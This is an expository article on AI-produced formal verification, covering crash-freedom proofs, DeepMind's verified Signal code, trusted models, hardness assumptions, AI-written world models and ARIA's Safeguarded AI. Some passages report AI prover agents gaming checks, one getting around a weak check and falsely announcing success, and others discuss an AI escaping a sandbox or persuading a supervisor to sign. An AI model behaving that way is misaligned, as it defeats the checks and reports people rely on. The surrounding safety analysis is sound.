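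Zellic's theorem assumes that the processor matches the one in the developers' virtual machine, that nothing outside the process interferes with it, and that the operating system never refuses a request for memory through either of the two usual system calls. The last assumption could hide real bugs, because many C programs don't check whether such a request succeeded. These programs would be safe in the model but might crash on a computer that had run out of memory. The theorem also doesn't rule out crashes during glibc's start-up, before the program's main function begins. Leip discloses these limits and calls the release a research preview.

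### Keles and Runtime Verification on what remains to be trusted

Alperen Keles, who writes about software testing, thinks AI has made formal verification mainstream and welcomes the change, but he objects to the phrase "formally verified software". Someone can confirm a bug report by reproducing the bug, but a proof makes a claim about all inputs, and a single mistake in the definitions, the model or the checker can invalidate it. Working on binaries removes the need to trust the compiler and the source language. Keles considers this a small part of the problem, since one still has to trust the models of the machine and of a Linux process, and both need validation.

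Keles also argues that when a verified compiler took years to build, its developers' reputations depended on proving something worthwhile, and other researchers reviewed the work and built on it. Such systems still had bugs. Now that AI has multiplied the amount of verified software, by Keles's guess perhaps a thousandfold, that kind of scrutiny can't keep up. Keles proposes speaking of verifying certain properties of a program and listing what one has to trust, and names the Anthropic project as one that already states its limits.

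The company Runtime Verification had made a similar criticism three weeks before the project appeared. Boris Cherny, who leads the development of Claude Code, had written that Opus 5.5 formalized one of Anthropic's software packages in Lean and produced 16 sets of fixes from a few short prompts. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) accept that the bugs were real, but object that the Lean version was Claude's interpretation of the code and might have left out a way the program can fail. They argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficulty moves to specifications, models and the choice of assumptions.

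Their example is a queue that several parts of a program use at once. Before anyone can prove it correct, someone has to decide whether "correct" means that it never corrupts memory, that items come out in the order they went in, or that no part of the program can block the others. They must also decide whether a request for memory can fail, a question that Zellic's theorem settles by assumption.

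The Anthropic project avoids the most serious problem that Tolmach and Klaus describe, because its theorems are about the actual bytes of the compiled program, not an AI system's paraphrase of the source. The project also converted tests into specifications automatically, which left Claude little room to weaken a statement it couldn't prove. This was possible because the property was so simple, whereas for the queue no such test exists until someone has made the decisions.

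The model of the machine must still be trusted, and Keles is right that a mistake in it could affect every theorem at once. But one shared model is easier to trust than 239 separate ones would be. Leip describes the checker and the execution model as work done once and shared by every program that anyone verifies with them. Each new proof that uses the model also gives people another reason to examine it. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's verification of code from the messaging app Signal has 6.5 million lines of proof, which depend on about 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and processor semantics.

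Anyone can also look for mistakes by running the model and a real processor on the same instructions and comparing the results, as the project did with its Python interpreter. A test run guards against assumptions that nothing can satisfy. Tolmach and Klaus show how easily these slip in. One AI translator had to formalize the false step "3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² = 51" (the right answer is 45), and it declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the false step became provable. Similarly, if a model of a Linux process contained a contradiction, every program would be provably safe in it. One complete run that satisfies all the assumptions rules that out.

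### Tests and models for AI systems

The project had a ready supply of specifications, which most safety certificates would lack. Developers had already written the fuzz tests for other reasons, and a crash is easy to define. AI developers also have large collections of tests, but many of them check whether an answer was honest or harmful, which a person or another model has to judge. No automatic conversion can turn that judgement into a theorem.

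Robots are a more promising case. Suppose engineers test a robot arm in simulation, with people standing in random positions, and a test fails if the arm touches anyone. As with a fuzz test, one could try to prove that the test never fails for any position. But the theorem would be about the simulator, which only approximates how arms and people move.

The second difference is that manufacturers build chips to match the RISC-V model, whereas the robot's simulator has to match the world. RISC-V's designers decided what each instruction does and wrote it down, so if a chip behaves differently, the chip is defective and the model is still right. But if a person steps in front of the robot in a way the simulator doesn't cover, the model is wrong.

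The project's methods are more directly useful for the ordinary software around an AI system, such as the parsers that read its output and the sandbox that confines it. This software runs on a processor and an operating system, and it must withstand any bytes it receives, including bytes chosen by a capable AI trying to escape. As with seL4, a crash-freedom theorem covers those bytes without anyone having to predict what the attacker will send. It would prevent only escapes that rely on a crash, since a parser that never crashes can still pass on a command it should have blocked.

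## Signal's encryption code verified by AlphaProof Code, 2026

In November 2026, Google DeepMind published theorems about libsignal, the reference implementation of the Signal Protocol. The messaging app Signal uses libsignal, and WhatsApp, Google Messages and Messenger use variants of the same protocol. The theorems cover both the program and anyone who might try to read users' messages or impersonate their friends. People who use an encrypted messenger need this broader coverage because a proof of crash-freedom covers only the program.

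A protocol is a set of rules for what two devices send each other and what they compute from it. Cryptographers had analysed Signal's rules for years, but a mistake in the code can make even a sound protocol insecure. Chaudhuri and colleagues describe their proofs as the first to connect a protocol's security guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation. In April, the Beneficial AI Foundation and the Lean FRO had set a similar goal when they challenged the Lean community to verify Signal (Bhargavan, 2026, *Software Verification in Lean*).

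### How AlphaProof Code works

AlphaProof Code takes part of its name from the 2024 olympiad prover, but its proofs came from agents running on a general language model, Gemini 4 Carbon. Researchers first prepared the specifications, using an AI agent to turn Signal's security goals into Lean statements, and human experts reviewed every statement. Claude Opus 5.5 also helped prepare the statements, according to Antipov (2026), in *Шифрование Signal прошло математическую проверку Google. Но вопросы к безопасности остались*.

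The framework also contains a formal semantics of AArch64, the 64-bit ARM instruction set that nearly all smartphones use. As with the RISC-V model in the crash-freedom project, this means the theorems are about the compiled program, so nobody has to trust the Rust compiler. A team of prover agents worked on the proofs autonomously, and the researchers wrote none of the proofs by hand.

A gatekeeper accepts an agent's proof into the finished result only if Lean's kernel has checked it against the approved specification. Suppose an agent can't prove that an attacker never learns a message. It could redefine "attacker" as someone who never receives any data, which would make the theorem trivial. The kernel would accept the proof, but the gatekeeper would reject it because the experts had approved a different definition.

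Two other 2026 projects show why this matters. *CryptoProver*, a system that verifies cryptographic libraries in Verus, lets its agent write internal specifications as well as proofs. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) warns that with this setup, the verifier's acceptance alone doesn't show that the agent kept the intended claim. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), on security software that AI agents wrote and verified in the language SPARK, reports that one agent got around a weak check and announced success.

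### Four security properties

The project proved ten theorems. They cover the handshake that starts a one-to-one conversation, called PQXDH, and the Triple Ratchet, which changes the key for every message. The main properties are:

- Secrecy of the handshake: only the two parties know the key they agree on at the start.
- Authentication: a message that appears to come from a contact does come from that contact.
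- Forward secrecy: an attacker who steals a key today can't use it to decrypt earlier messages.
- Post-compromise security: after a theft of keys, later messages become secret again, unless the attacker actively interferes with the next key update.

The handshake has to produce a shared key even if someone reads everything the two devices send. A toy version of the classic method, Diffie–Hellman, shows how. Alice and Bob publicly agree to use powers of 5 and keep only the remainder after division by 23. Alice picks the secret number 6 and sends the remainder of 5⁶, which is 8. Bob picks 15 and sends the remainder of 5¹⁵, which is 19. Alice raises 19 to the power 6, Bob raises 8 to the power 15, and both get the remainder 2, their shared key. An eavesdropper sees 8 and 19 and would have to work out one of the secret exponents. This is easy with numbers this small, but there is no known practical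 way to do it on an ordinary computer when the numbers are large and well chosen.

Forward secrecy comes from a one-way function, which is easy to compute and impractical to reverse. After each message, the phone applies the function to the current key to get the next one and deletes the old key. A thief who steals the fifth key can compute the sixth and seventh but not the fourth.

This also means that the one-way function can't lock the thief out again. To do that, the two phones regularly repeat an exchange like the one above with fresh random secrets and mix the result into their keys. A thief who only listens can't compute the new keys, but one who intercepts the exchange and substitutes their own numbers can. This is the reason for the condition on post-compromise security.

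### Perfect cryptography and hard problems

The theorems come in two kinds, which differ in how they describe cryptography.

Symbolic proofs treat encryption as perfect. A message m encrypted with a key k is an expression, enc(m, k), and the attacker has a fixed list of permitted operations, which can extract m from enc(m, k) only with k. Guessing the key or learning half of the message is therefore impossible by definition. The attacker may combine the permitted operations in any order, any number of times, and the theorem is that no combination produces the secret. This approach is good at finding mistakes in the logic of a protocol, such as a message that an attacker can replay in another conversation. It doesn't measure how well the actual encrypted bytes hide their contents.

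Computational proofs are more realistic. The attacker is any algorithm with limited computing time, and it works on actual strings of bits. In the standard test for secrecy, the attacker chooses two messages, receives the encryption of one of them, picked at random, and has to guess which. Pure guessing succeeds half the time, and the attacker's advantage is how far its success rate is from ½. The proof converts any attacker A on the protocol into an algorithm B for a mathematical problem that people believe to be hard, such as the large version of the eavesdropper's problem above. A typical result has the form

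Adv(A) ≤ q · Adv(B) + δ,

where q is the number of conversations and δ a tiny allowance for accidents, such as two random keys coinciding. To take illustrative numbers, if there are 2³⁰ conversations (about a billion) and no feasible algorithm solves the hard problem with a probability above 2⁻¹⁰⁰, then the attacker's advantage is at most about 2⁻⁷⁰, or one in 10²¹. The claim that no feasible algorithm does better is called a hardness assumption, and the proof doesn't establish it.

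A large quantum computer could solve the Diffie–Hellman problem, so an attacker could record messages now and decrypt them later. PQXDH guards against this by also using an algorithm designed to resist quantum computers. It derives the key from both results, so someone who breaks only one algorithm still lacks the other result.

EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the computational proofs cover only attackers with conventional computers, while a symbolic proof establishes that the handshake stays secret from a future quantum attacker. The strongest claim about quantum computers therefore rests on the symbolic model, a less realistic description of cryptography. The Triple Ratchet's post-quantum component, SPQR, should let a conversation recover from a theft of keys even if the thief has a quantum computer. But the theorem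 establishes only that adding SPQR makes the protocol no weaker than the older Double Ratchet, according to anoni.net's *Machine-checked proofs for Signal's one-to-one chats and a US grand jury subpoena* (2026).

### 6.5 million lines of proof on 26,000 trusted ones

| Item | Size or effort |
|---|---|
| Machine code covered | about 560 KB, or 140,000 instructions |
| Lean proof | about 6.5 million lines |
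| Trusted specifications and definitions | about 18,000 lines |
| Trusted AArch64 semantics | about 8,000 lines |
| People and time for the proofs | 5 people, 4 weeks |

*Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) gives two figures for the length of the proof. Its one-sentence web summary gives "over three million lines", while its main text, quoted by the security expert Bruce Schneier in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (2026), gives over six million. The summary probably dates from an earlier stage of the work. The technical report's figure of 6.5 million is the better one, and it fits the main text.

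The Signal proof has about 46 lines per instruction, compared with 33 in the crash-freedom project. The comparison is rough because the two projects used different proof assistants, but the difference is small given how much more the Signal theorems cover. Most of the proof text in both projects may come from following the machine code step by step.

The Signal project took five people four weeks, which is less than five person-months, whereas the seL4 proof took 11 person-years even without its reusable tools. Signal was easier in one respect, because the project could build on earlier formal work on the protocol, done without AI. The comparison also leaves out computing. Google DeepMind hasn't disclosed what it cost, and Google told Wired that the method is computationally demanding, according to VPNLab.io's *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* (2026). Chaudhuri told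 Wired that the method is still a long way from working for all software.

People don't need to read the 6.5 million lines, but they do need to read the 26,000 trusted lines. At 100 lines an hour, that would take 260 hours, or more than six working weeks. The trusted lines are over four times as many as the lines of definitions behind the classification of finite simple groups. Google DeepMind's experts reviewed every specification. The agents also audited the finished work and marked about 1% of it for a second look by people. If that means 1% of the Lean code, people still had about 65,000 lines to review.

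The trusted lines include descriptions of the basic cryptographic functions, such as the one that encrypts a block of data. The project assumed that libsignal's code for these functions behaves as described. AI could probably supply the missing proofs. CryptoProver verified two production libraries, curve25519-dalek for elliptic-curve arithmetic and a version of the cipher ChaCha20, within hours of receiving the contracts and a trusted library of basic facts. It didn't change the executable code. For curve25519-dalek, it covered only the portable version, not the faster processor-specific ones. Adding these results to the Signal proofs would take more work, because CryptoProver works on Rust source code and the Signal theorems are about machine code.

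### Two old bugs and fifteen gaps

The team tested whether the specifications were too weak by putting two libsignal bugs, both fixed long ago, back into separate copies of the program. One made the program save an unsafe session state. The other broke a check on a public key when two parties reconnected. A phone that accepts the wrong public key may encrypt its messages for an attacker.

In both cases, AlphaProof Code proved that the altered program violates one of the symbolic security theorems. These proofs are much better evidence than failed proof attempts, because a prover can also fail on correct code. They show that the theorems depend on details of the code and would have ruled out two mistakes that Signal's developers made.

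Two bugs are a small sample, and both were known when people wrote the specifications. *The Prover Is the Judge* describes a less reassuring case, in which AI-written code derived its keys in a transposed order and passed every proof obligation. Such mistakes are easy to miss because two copies of a program that swaps its encryption and authentication keys can still communicate with each other. A theorem that the copies agree would also hold, so the specification has to state the correct order.

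The project found no new vulnerabilities in the parts of libsignal it covered. According to Antipov, it did find 15 gaps and errors in an earlier published analysis of the Double Ratchet. None was a flaw in Signal's code, but they show that a machine-checked proof can reveal problems in the analysis of even a protocol that specialists have examined closely.

### The attacker as a partial world model

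Of all the verified software so far, this comes closest to the safety certificate that Dalrymple and colleagues describe. The crash-freedom theorems also hold for hostile inputs, but there the attacker only chooses one string of bytes. In the Signal theorems, the attacker acts over time and controls the network and the servers, so it can read, delay, delete, alter or invent messages. It can also steal long-term keys or all the data held by one party's program, and the theorems then state which messages are still safe. The claim is about an outcome outside the program, namely what somebody else can find out.

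The attacker model is therefore a partial world model, covering only theft of certain kinds and everything an attacker can do to the conversation through the network. As with seL4, nobody has to predict what the attacker will do, because the theorems hold for every strategy the model allows. This approach runs into a problem with human behaviour in general, because a self-driving car that had to be safe whatever people did could never drive.

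Cryptography avoids that problem for two reasons. First, everything the attacker does to the conversation arrives as a message, and a program can reject any message that fails a check. Second, the theorems cover secrecy and authenticity, which a program can protect without the attacker's cooperation. They don't guarantee that messages arrive, because an attacker who controls the network can block them all.

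Cryptographers had also been modeling attackers for decades. Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao described the symbolic attacker in the early 1980s, and later researchers refined such models whenever someone found an attack that an existing model excluded. AlphaProof Code's specifications could draw on this work. Most of the harms that people worry about from AI have no similar history of modeling.

Some AI safety problems do have the same structure. Suppose an AI system may carry out certain actions only with a human supervisor's digital signature. An authentication theorem could treat the AI system as the attacker, and it would hold however clever the system was, as long as the system couldn't steal the key or break the signature scheme. The theorem would not cover an AI system that persuades the supervisor to sign.

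### A stolen phone and other ways around the theorems

Forward secrecy protects encrypted messages that an attacker recorded as they crossed the network. But Signal normally keeps old conversations on the phone so that people can reread them, and a thief with the unlocked phone can read them too. The theorems don't help against that. A reader commented under Schneier's post that without security at the endpoints "you've got worse than nothing", which is too harsh, since most eavesdroppers don't have the phone.

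Other attacks avoid the encryption in less obvious ways:

- The theorems assume that both parties already have each other's genuine identity keys. If an attacker supplies a false key at first contact, the victim gets a perfectly secure conversation with the attacker. Signal added an automatic key check in August 2026, but the project didn't examine it.
- The machine-code theorems apply only if each person uses a single device. Attackers can sometimes trick people into linking an additional device to their account, which then receives their messages legitimately.
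- The project didn't verify the code that generates keys. If that code picked secrets from only a million possibilities, an attacker could try them all.
- Side channels, such as the time or electrical power that a calculation takes, can reveal a key even when every output is correct. A model that describes only what instructions compute can't represent them.

The team verified a small command-line program, built for Linux and linked with libsignal, rather than the app on people's phones. Chaudhuri and colleagues expect the results to apply to the mobile apps if these run the protocol code unchanged, which is plausible but unproved. They leave group chats for future work. WhatsApp has its own software, and according to Antipov, a separate study in 2026 found differences between libsignal and the implementation in WhatsApp Web.

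Encryption also leaves some facts about users unprotected. In October 2026, a US grand jury subpoenaed Signal for information about four phone numbers. Only one had an account, and Signal handed over when the account was created and the date it last connected. It had no messages to hand over. This is an excellent result for most users, but for someone in danger, the existence of an account could matter.

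Chaudhuri and colleagues stated these exclusions, so others can see which risks need another defence. The exclusions don't make the theorems weak, but a user who hears that an AI system proved Signal secure is unlikely to ask how many devices the theorem covers.

### Hardness assumptions after December 2026

A stolen phone is outside the attacker model. A failed hardness assumption is worse in one way, because it undermines a guarantee inside the model, yet every proof remains correct and Lean would still accept it. If somebody found a method that solved the hard problem with probability 2⁻³⁰ instead of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, then with 2³⁰ conversations, the illustrative bound above on the attacker's advantage would rise to about 1. That is the maximum possible advantage, so the theorem would no longer rule out any attack.

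In a joint statement on December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies consider them no immediate threat to the public, and they don't affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which depend on different mathematics. The statement names no algorithm, so readers can't tell from it whether Signal's encryption is affected.

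The announcement shows how a certificate can lose its value without any change to the code, the proof or the checker. If someone had proved a program secure on the assumption that one of the affected problems is hard, the proof would still be correct, but it would guarantee less than people had thought.

A formal proof makes such a failure easier to handle if it lists its assumptions. Engineers can then find every certificate that depends on the broken assumption, replace the algorithm and prove the theorem again, perhaps within weeks if AI does the work. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, years earlier than they intended. But replacing an algorithm can't protect messages that an attacker has already recorded.

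The evidence for a hardness assumption is that capable people have tried for a long time to solve the problem and failed. According to the joint statement, cryptographic systems likewise earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them. But decades of human failure are weaker evidence about what an AI system can do, and the December findings came from tests of AI systems. World models have the same difficulty, because a capable AI system may do things nobody has tried. Cryptographers at least know exactly which claim to attack, because a hardness assumption fits in a few lines of mathematics. A model of a hospital or a power grid consists of thousands of smaller assumptions, and somebody has to write them all down before anyone can test them.

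## AI-written models of the world

A car is travelling at 20 metres per second, or 72 km/h, when the driver brakes. On a dry road it loses 7 m/s of speed every second, so it stops after about 2.9 seconds. Its average speed is 10 m/s, so it covers about 29 metres. In general, a car with speed v and deceleration a needs v²/(2a) metres to stop. On a wet road, where the car can decelerate at only 4 m/s², the distance is 50 metres.

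Suppose an engineer assumes that the car brakes at 7 m/s² and proves that it stops within 30 metres. The proof is valid and every checker will accept it, but on the wet road the car is still moving at more than 45 km/h when it passes the 30-metre mark.

The model also leaves out the delay before the brakes take hold. A delay of half a second adds 10 metres to the stopping distance, so the car can't stop within the limit even on a dry road. A reviewer can look up whether 7 is a sensible number, but the missing delay is harder to notice because nothing in the formula refers to it.

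The proofs about compiled libraries and Signal could use models of processors and attackers that people had refined for years. Many safety certificates would need new models, which AI would help write under the guaranteed safe AI proposal.

### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models by how much safety each would provide if it were built successfully. The braking examples in the last column are illustrations.

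| Level | World model | For the braking car |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data | A driving system trained on recorded journeys |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A neural network that predicts where the car will stop |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models, tested against models that people wrote | A system that proposes many braking models and should give the textbook one enough weight |
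| 3 | Causal models with probabilities, fully audited by experts | A program with a range of road conditions, which tyre engineers have read |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound simplifications of physical laws | A friction model derived from the physics of rubber and asphalt |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | "The software never brakes and accelerates at once", whatever the road does |

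A level 3 program ranks above a level 1 network because an expert can find out what the program assumes. The network might still predict stopping distances more accurately, so a higher level doesn't mean better predictions.

Engineers can write a model by hand, as they have for aircraft controllers. Dalrymple and colleagues put this method at level 4 or 5. That seems high, because their examples include epidemic simulators, which nobody has derived from the laws of physics. A program written by a language model could reach level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit it.

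Another method is to learn a probability distribution over many candidate models. In the braking case, a system might start with 90% on the dry-road model and 10% on the wet-road one. Until it learns more, it can't give the 30-metre claim more than 90%. A single observed stop of 48 metres would shift almost all the probability to the wet-road model. Using a distribution counteracts a common fault of machine learning systems, being confidently wrong in new situations. But the exact calculation is usually intractable, so systems have to approximate it. Also, no amount of data can raise the probability of an icy road if none of the candidate models includes ice.

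The most ambitious method is to prove that a model follows from fundamental physics. This would take an immense amount of computing, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest working in layers, as scientists do when they model a fluid in terms of molecules and molecules in terms of atoms. A certificate could also combine models of different strengths, such as a strong model of a car's sensors and a weaker one of pedestrians.

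### Models written as programs

Most of the experimental evidence concerns language models that write world models as programs, usually for games. In WorldCoder, an early system from 2024, a language model wrote Python functions that predicted the next state of a small grid world and the reward for each action. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, it built a simulation instead of acting as one, so the finished program could run without the language model.

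WorldCoder revised its program until it matched past experience. According to *Schema* (2026), it also used an optimistic criterion, which favours programs in which the agent can find a way to a reward. That is sensible for an agent that has to explore, but when two models fit the data equally well, a safety certificate should be based on the one in which more can go wrong.

WorldCoder searched for a single program that explained everything, but this became impractical in more complex environments. *PoE-World* (Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues, 2025) used hundreds of small programs instead. One might encode the rule that a player who touches a skull dies, and another how fast the player moves left. Each program gives probabilities for the next moment. The system raises each program's probabilities to a power that reflects how well that program has fitted the data, then multiplies the results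 together.

Suppose a program with a weight of 2 gives "moves left" a probability of 0.8 and "stays put" 0.2, and a program with a weight of 1 gives them 0.4 and 0.6. Raising each probability to the power of its program's weight and multiplying gives 0.8² × 0.4 = 0.256 for moving left and 0.2² × 0.6 = 0.024 for staying put. Rescaling these to add up to 1 makes moving left about 91% likely. A program whose rule doesn't apply gives every outcome the same probability, so it doesn't affect the result.

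The system learned two Atari games, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, from demonstrations of fewer than 1,000 frames each and at most 3,000 steps of practice. In Montezuma's Revenge, it scored 100 points in both the original game and a rearranged version it hadn't seen demonstrated. Every other method scored zero, including a standard reinforcement learner after 20 million steps. In Pong, it lost by about 12 points on average and WorldCoder lost by 17, while the reinforcement learner won by 17 after 20 million steps.

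Learning this much from less than a minute of play is impressive, but the programs relied on lists of objects and positions from an object detector that the researchers had adjusted by hand for each game. Piriyakulkij and colleagues also consider Atari games, like the real world, too complex for any learnable program to simulate perfectly. Their model therefore tends to allow too many futures. For example, it predicts a generic downward path for a falling player instead of the exact landing. A certificate could use a model that allows too many futures, but only with a guarantee that what really happens is always among them, and game scores don't provide that guarantee.

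### DeepMind's ten games

In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the written rules of a game and records of five games played with random moves. Gemini wrote a Python version of the game. Automatic tests compared the program's predictions for each move with the records, and Gemini revised the program until it passed every test or no attempts were left. A conventional planner then used the program to look ahead and choose moves.

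The researchers tried this on ten games, four of which they had invented so that Gemini couldn't have seen them. They checked each program on 10,000 new moves. The programs for the five games without hidden information, including backgammon and a new variant of chess, were highly accurate. The results for the other five were more uneven:

| Game | Moves predicted correctly | Hidden information inferred correctly |
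|---|---|---|
| Quadranto (new) | 100% | 99% |
| Leduc poker | 99.8% | 100% |
| Bargaining | 98.3% | 100% |
| Hand of war (new) | 98.1% | 94% |
| Gin rummy | 75% | 54% |

For gin rummy, the paper's text gives 79% instead of 75%, but both figures are poor. The researchers attribute this to the game's scoring, which has several interdependent stages. The last column also assumes that the training records revealed the hidden information afterwards. Without it, the figure fell from 100% to 67% for bargaining and from 54% to 10% for gin rummy. Few real systems reveal their hidden information afterwards, so the lower figures are probably a better guide to modelling a hospital or a market.

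In nine of the ten games, the planner using its AI-written program beat or matched Gemini 2.5 Pro playing directly. In gin rummy, this was mainly because Gemini played very badly.

All the programs in the table except the one for gin rummy passed every test on the training records, yet three of the four made mistakes on new moves. The accuracy figures are also measurements, not proved bounds. If Hand of war's error rate of 1.9% were an upper limit for every step, the (1 − ε)ⁿ formula from the guaranteed safe AI paper would give a guarantee of only about 69% over 20 moves. But the 1.9% is an average over moves sampled from test games, and the error rate may be much higher in the situations that a planner selects.

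### A model that passed every test and lost

Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, tested this with a form of chess on a 5 × 5 board. Under an extra rule, the player with more pieces after 100 turns wins. Random players rarely last that long, so the rule decided only 2.5% of their games, but it decided about half the games between competent planners.

OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini wrote the game as a program from rules that left out the tiebreak. To pass, a program had to reproduce about 40 random games perfectly. Nine of 20 attempts passed, all with samples in which the tiebreak never decided a game. A planner using these programs won 34.5% of its games against the same planner with the true rules, compared with 49.9% in an even match. To isolate the effect of the missing rule, Aguilar Martín also tested a hand-written program that lacked only the tiebreak. This program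 was wrong in less than 1% of the positions the planner visited, but its win rate was 40.4%, compared with 49.5% in an even match.

If a rule matters in a fraction r of random games, a test of N random games misses it with probability (1 − r)ᴺ. When r is 2.5%, a test of 40 games has about a 36% chance of missing the rule, and a test of 200 games has less than a 1% chance. But if a rule matters in only one random game in 10,000, a test of 200 games misses it 98% of the time.

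The same reasoning leads to an error bound, which Aguilar Martín proves for programs that infer hidden information. If random play has a probability p of running into an error, then N games in a row show none with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, which is at most e^(−pN). Setting this equal to a small number δ gives

p ≤ ln(1/δ)/N

with confidence 1 − δ. After 2,000 games without a mismatch, one can therefore be 95% confident that random play meets an error less than 0.15% of the time.

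This guarantee holds for games of any size, but it covers only random play. Aguilar Martín built a small game, Beacon, to show how limited such a guarantee can be. A deliberately faulty program passed all 8,156 checks from 2,000 random games, but a planner that relied on it lost every game. Replacing one of the 2,000 random games with one played by a trusted planner exposed the fault.

The trusted planner knew the true rules, and nobody has such a planner for a physical system. A bounded search for counterexamples also found the fault, after examining 17 positions, but it too had the true game to compare with. More data didn't solve the problem either. In every setting Aguilar Martín tried, GPT-5 models translated the rules they were given but failed to work out the missing one, even from examples chosen to reveal it.

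Checking every case is possible for very small worlds. Tic-tac-toe has 5,478 reachable positions, and an AI-written version agreed with the true game on all 16,167 possible moves. This check amounts to a proof that the model is right, but it required a complete list of positions and a correct answer for each.

Other work in 2026 made program-based models more capable and easier to inspect. *VisualPatchWorld* (Bai, 2026) reports a system that uses code to represent how a scene changes and can take the scene's current state from images. It succeeded on 69% of planning tasks on average, 23.5 percentage points more than the best earlier code-based method. The agent in *Schema* revises an explicit program as it learns, so a person can inspect and replay each change. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, concludes that programs are easier to verify than neural simulators but that each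 environment needs its own program. Writing these programs will be less of an obstacle as AI gets cheaper, though people would still have to audit every one.

### Physics in Lean

Games have written rules, whereas a model of a machine has to start from physics. Lean can check the steps from physical assumptions to a conclusion, and the braking claim takes only a few lines:

```
theorem stops_in_time (v a : ℝ) (hv : v = 20) (ha : a = 7) :
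    v ^ 2 / (2 * a) ≤ 30 := by
  rw [hv, ha]
  norm_num
```

The speed and the deceleration appear as hypotheses, `hv` and `ha`. Lean checks that the conclusion follows from them, but it cannot check whether they hold on a real road. The formula v²/(2a) is also an assumption. A fuller version would define the car's position over time and derive the formula from constant deceleration, but it would still have to assume the value of 7 for the deceleration.

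People have formalized several parts of science in Lean. Maxwell Bobbin, Tyler Josephson and colleagues formalized two theories of how gases stick to surfaces, along with Boyle's law and the equations of motion for constant acceleration. To write the proofs in Lean, they had to state mathematical conditions that the original derivations had left out. The physicist Joseph Tooby-Smith started PhysLean, a library of definitions and theorems from areas such as electromagnetism and quantum mechanics.

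Such libraries are a step towards level 4, and AI could probably extend them quickly. Agents that can formalize a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry should be able to formalize a mechanics textbook. But a certificate for a particular car needs both the laws of motion and the condition of that car's tyres, which the textbook doesn't contain.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The most direct attempt to turn guaranteed safe AI into working tools is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It was designed by David Dalrymple, who was also lead author on the guaranteed safe AI paper. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) describes a plan to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would check another system's actions against a world model and a safety specification. By its end, the programme was to demonstrate a gatekeeper in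 at least one narrow area, such as balancing an electricity grid.

The plan began with a new modelling language. Engineers already use many kinds of model, including differential equations for continuous motion and state machines for software. Modelling a power grid requires several kinds at once, because its software switches equipment on and off while voltages change continuously and demand varies unpredictably. The new language had to combine all of these. It also had to be readable, because every guarantee would depend on the models and experts would audit them.

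Dalrymple wanted to fine-tune AI systems to help write the models. They would take measurements from spreadsheets and engineering drawings, extract equations from scientific papers, and discuss each part of a model with experts, much as programmers review one another's code. ARIA set aside £18 million for this and other machine-learning work. In April 2025, the University of Oxford announced that nine UK teams would work on the applications (*Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*, 2025).

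The programme then changed direction twice. In November 2025, it cancelled the machine-learning part shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple wrote in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. The £18 million went to the modelling and proof tools instead. Later, ARIA dropped a planned funding round for physical applications and made cybersecurity the main focus, but let existing projects finish.

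Nora Ammann, who took over as director, published a revised plan in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026. One reason it gives for the changes is that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper approach had become less likely. The plan still includes physical systems, but as a later step, and the programme ends in 2027.

Relying on general models looks sound for proofs, since general models wrote most of the large proofs of 2026. That doesn't show whether they are equally good at modelling power grids or hospitals. ARIA's change of course made this programme less likely to provide an answer, because the cancelled parts included both the specialized training for modelling and the next round of physical demonstrations.

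The results so far are mostly foundational. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme lists 22 theory projects, which are together meant to produce a single, dissertation-length definition of the modelling languages. As of December 2026, the programme's page highlights one modelling project, on the supply of medicines. The team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built a library of mathematical models of supply-chain processes, and is testing applications with companies. The page reports no proved guarantee for a supply chain. It also announces £22 million for eight cybersecurity projects, whose aims include containing AI agents and protecting code on Android devices.

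Moving to cybersecurity makes sense if the aim is to produce useful proofs quickly, since the crash-freedom and Signal projects show that AI can already do this. It also means the programme will mostly work in areas where good models are easiest to get.

### The dispute over proofs about the physical world

In 2024, Andrew Dickson argued in an essay on the limits of formal verification that strong proofs about AI systems in the physical world are out of reach. Proofs are about symbols, so they apply to the world only as far as the symbols match it. The AI threats that people fear most involve things like pathogens, human minds and societies, which are too complex to model in enough detail. Even a perfect model would need measurements of the starting conditions that nobody could take. Dickson concluded that proofs could at best provide guarantees about rough approximations over short periods.

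The braking proof illustrates the first step. Supporters of guaranteed safe AI accept that step because they define a certificate relative to a world model, but they disagree with Dickson about how much a proof about an approximation is worth.

One reply is to make the model conservative. If the engineer assumes only that the deceleration is at least 4 m/s², the proof gives 50 metres and covers both dry and wet roads. Nobody has to measure the exact condition of the road, which answers much of Dickson's point about starting conditions. However, the car must keep a longer gap to the car in front, and that gap soon becomes impractical if the guarantee has to cover every road condition. On ice that allows only 1 m/s², the car needs 200 metres.

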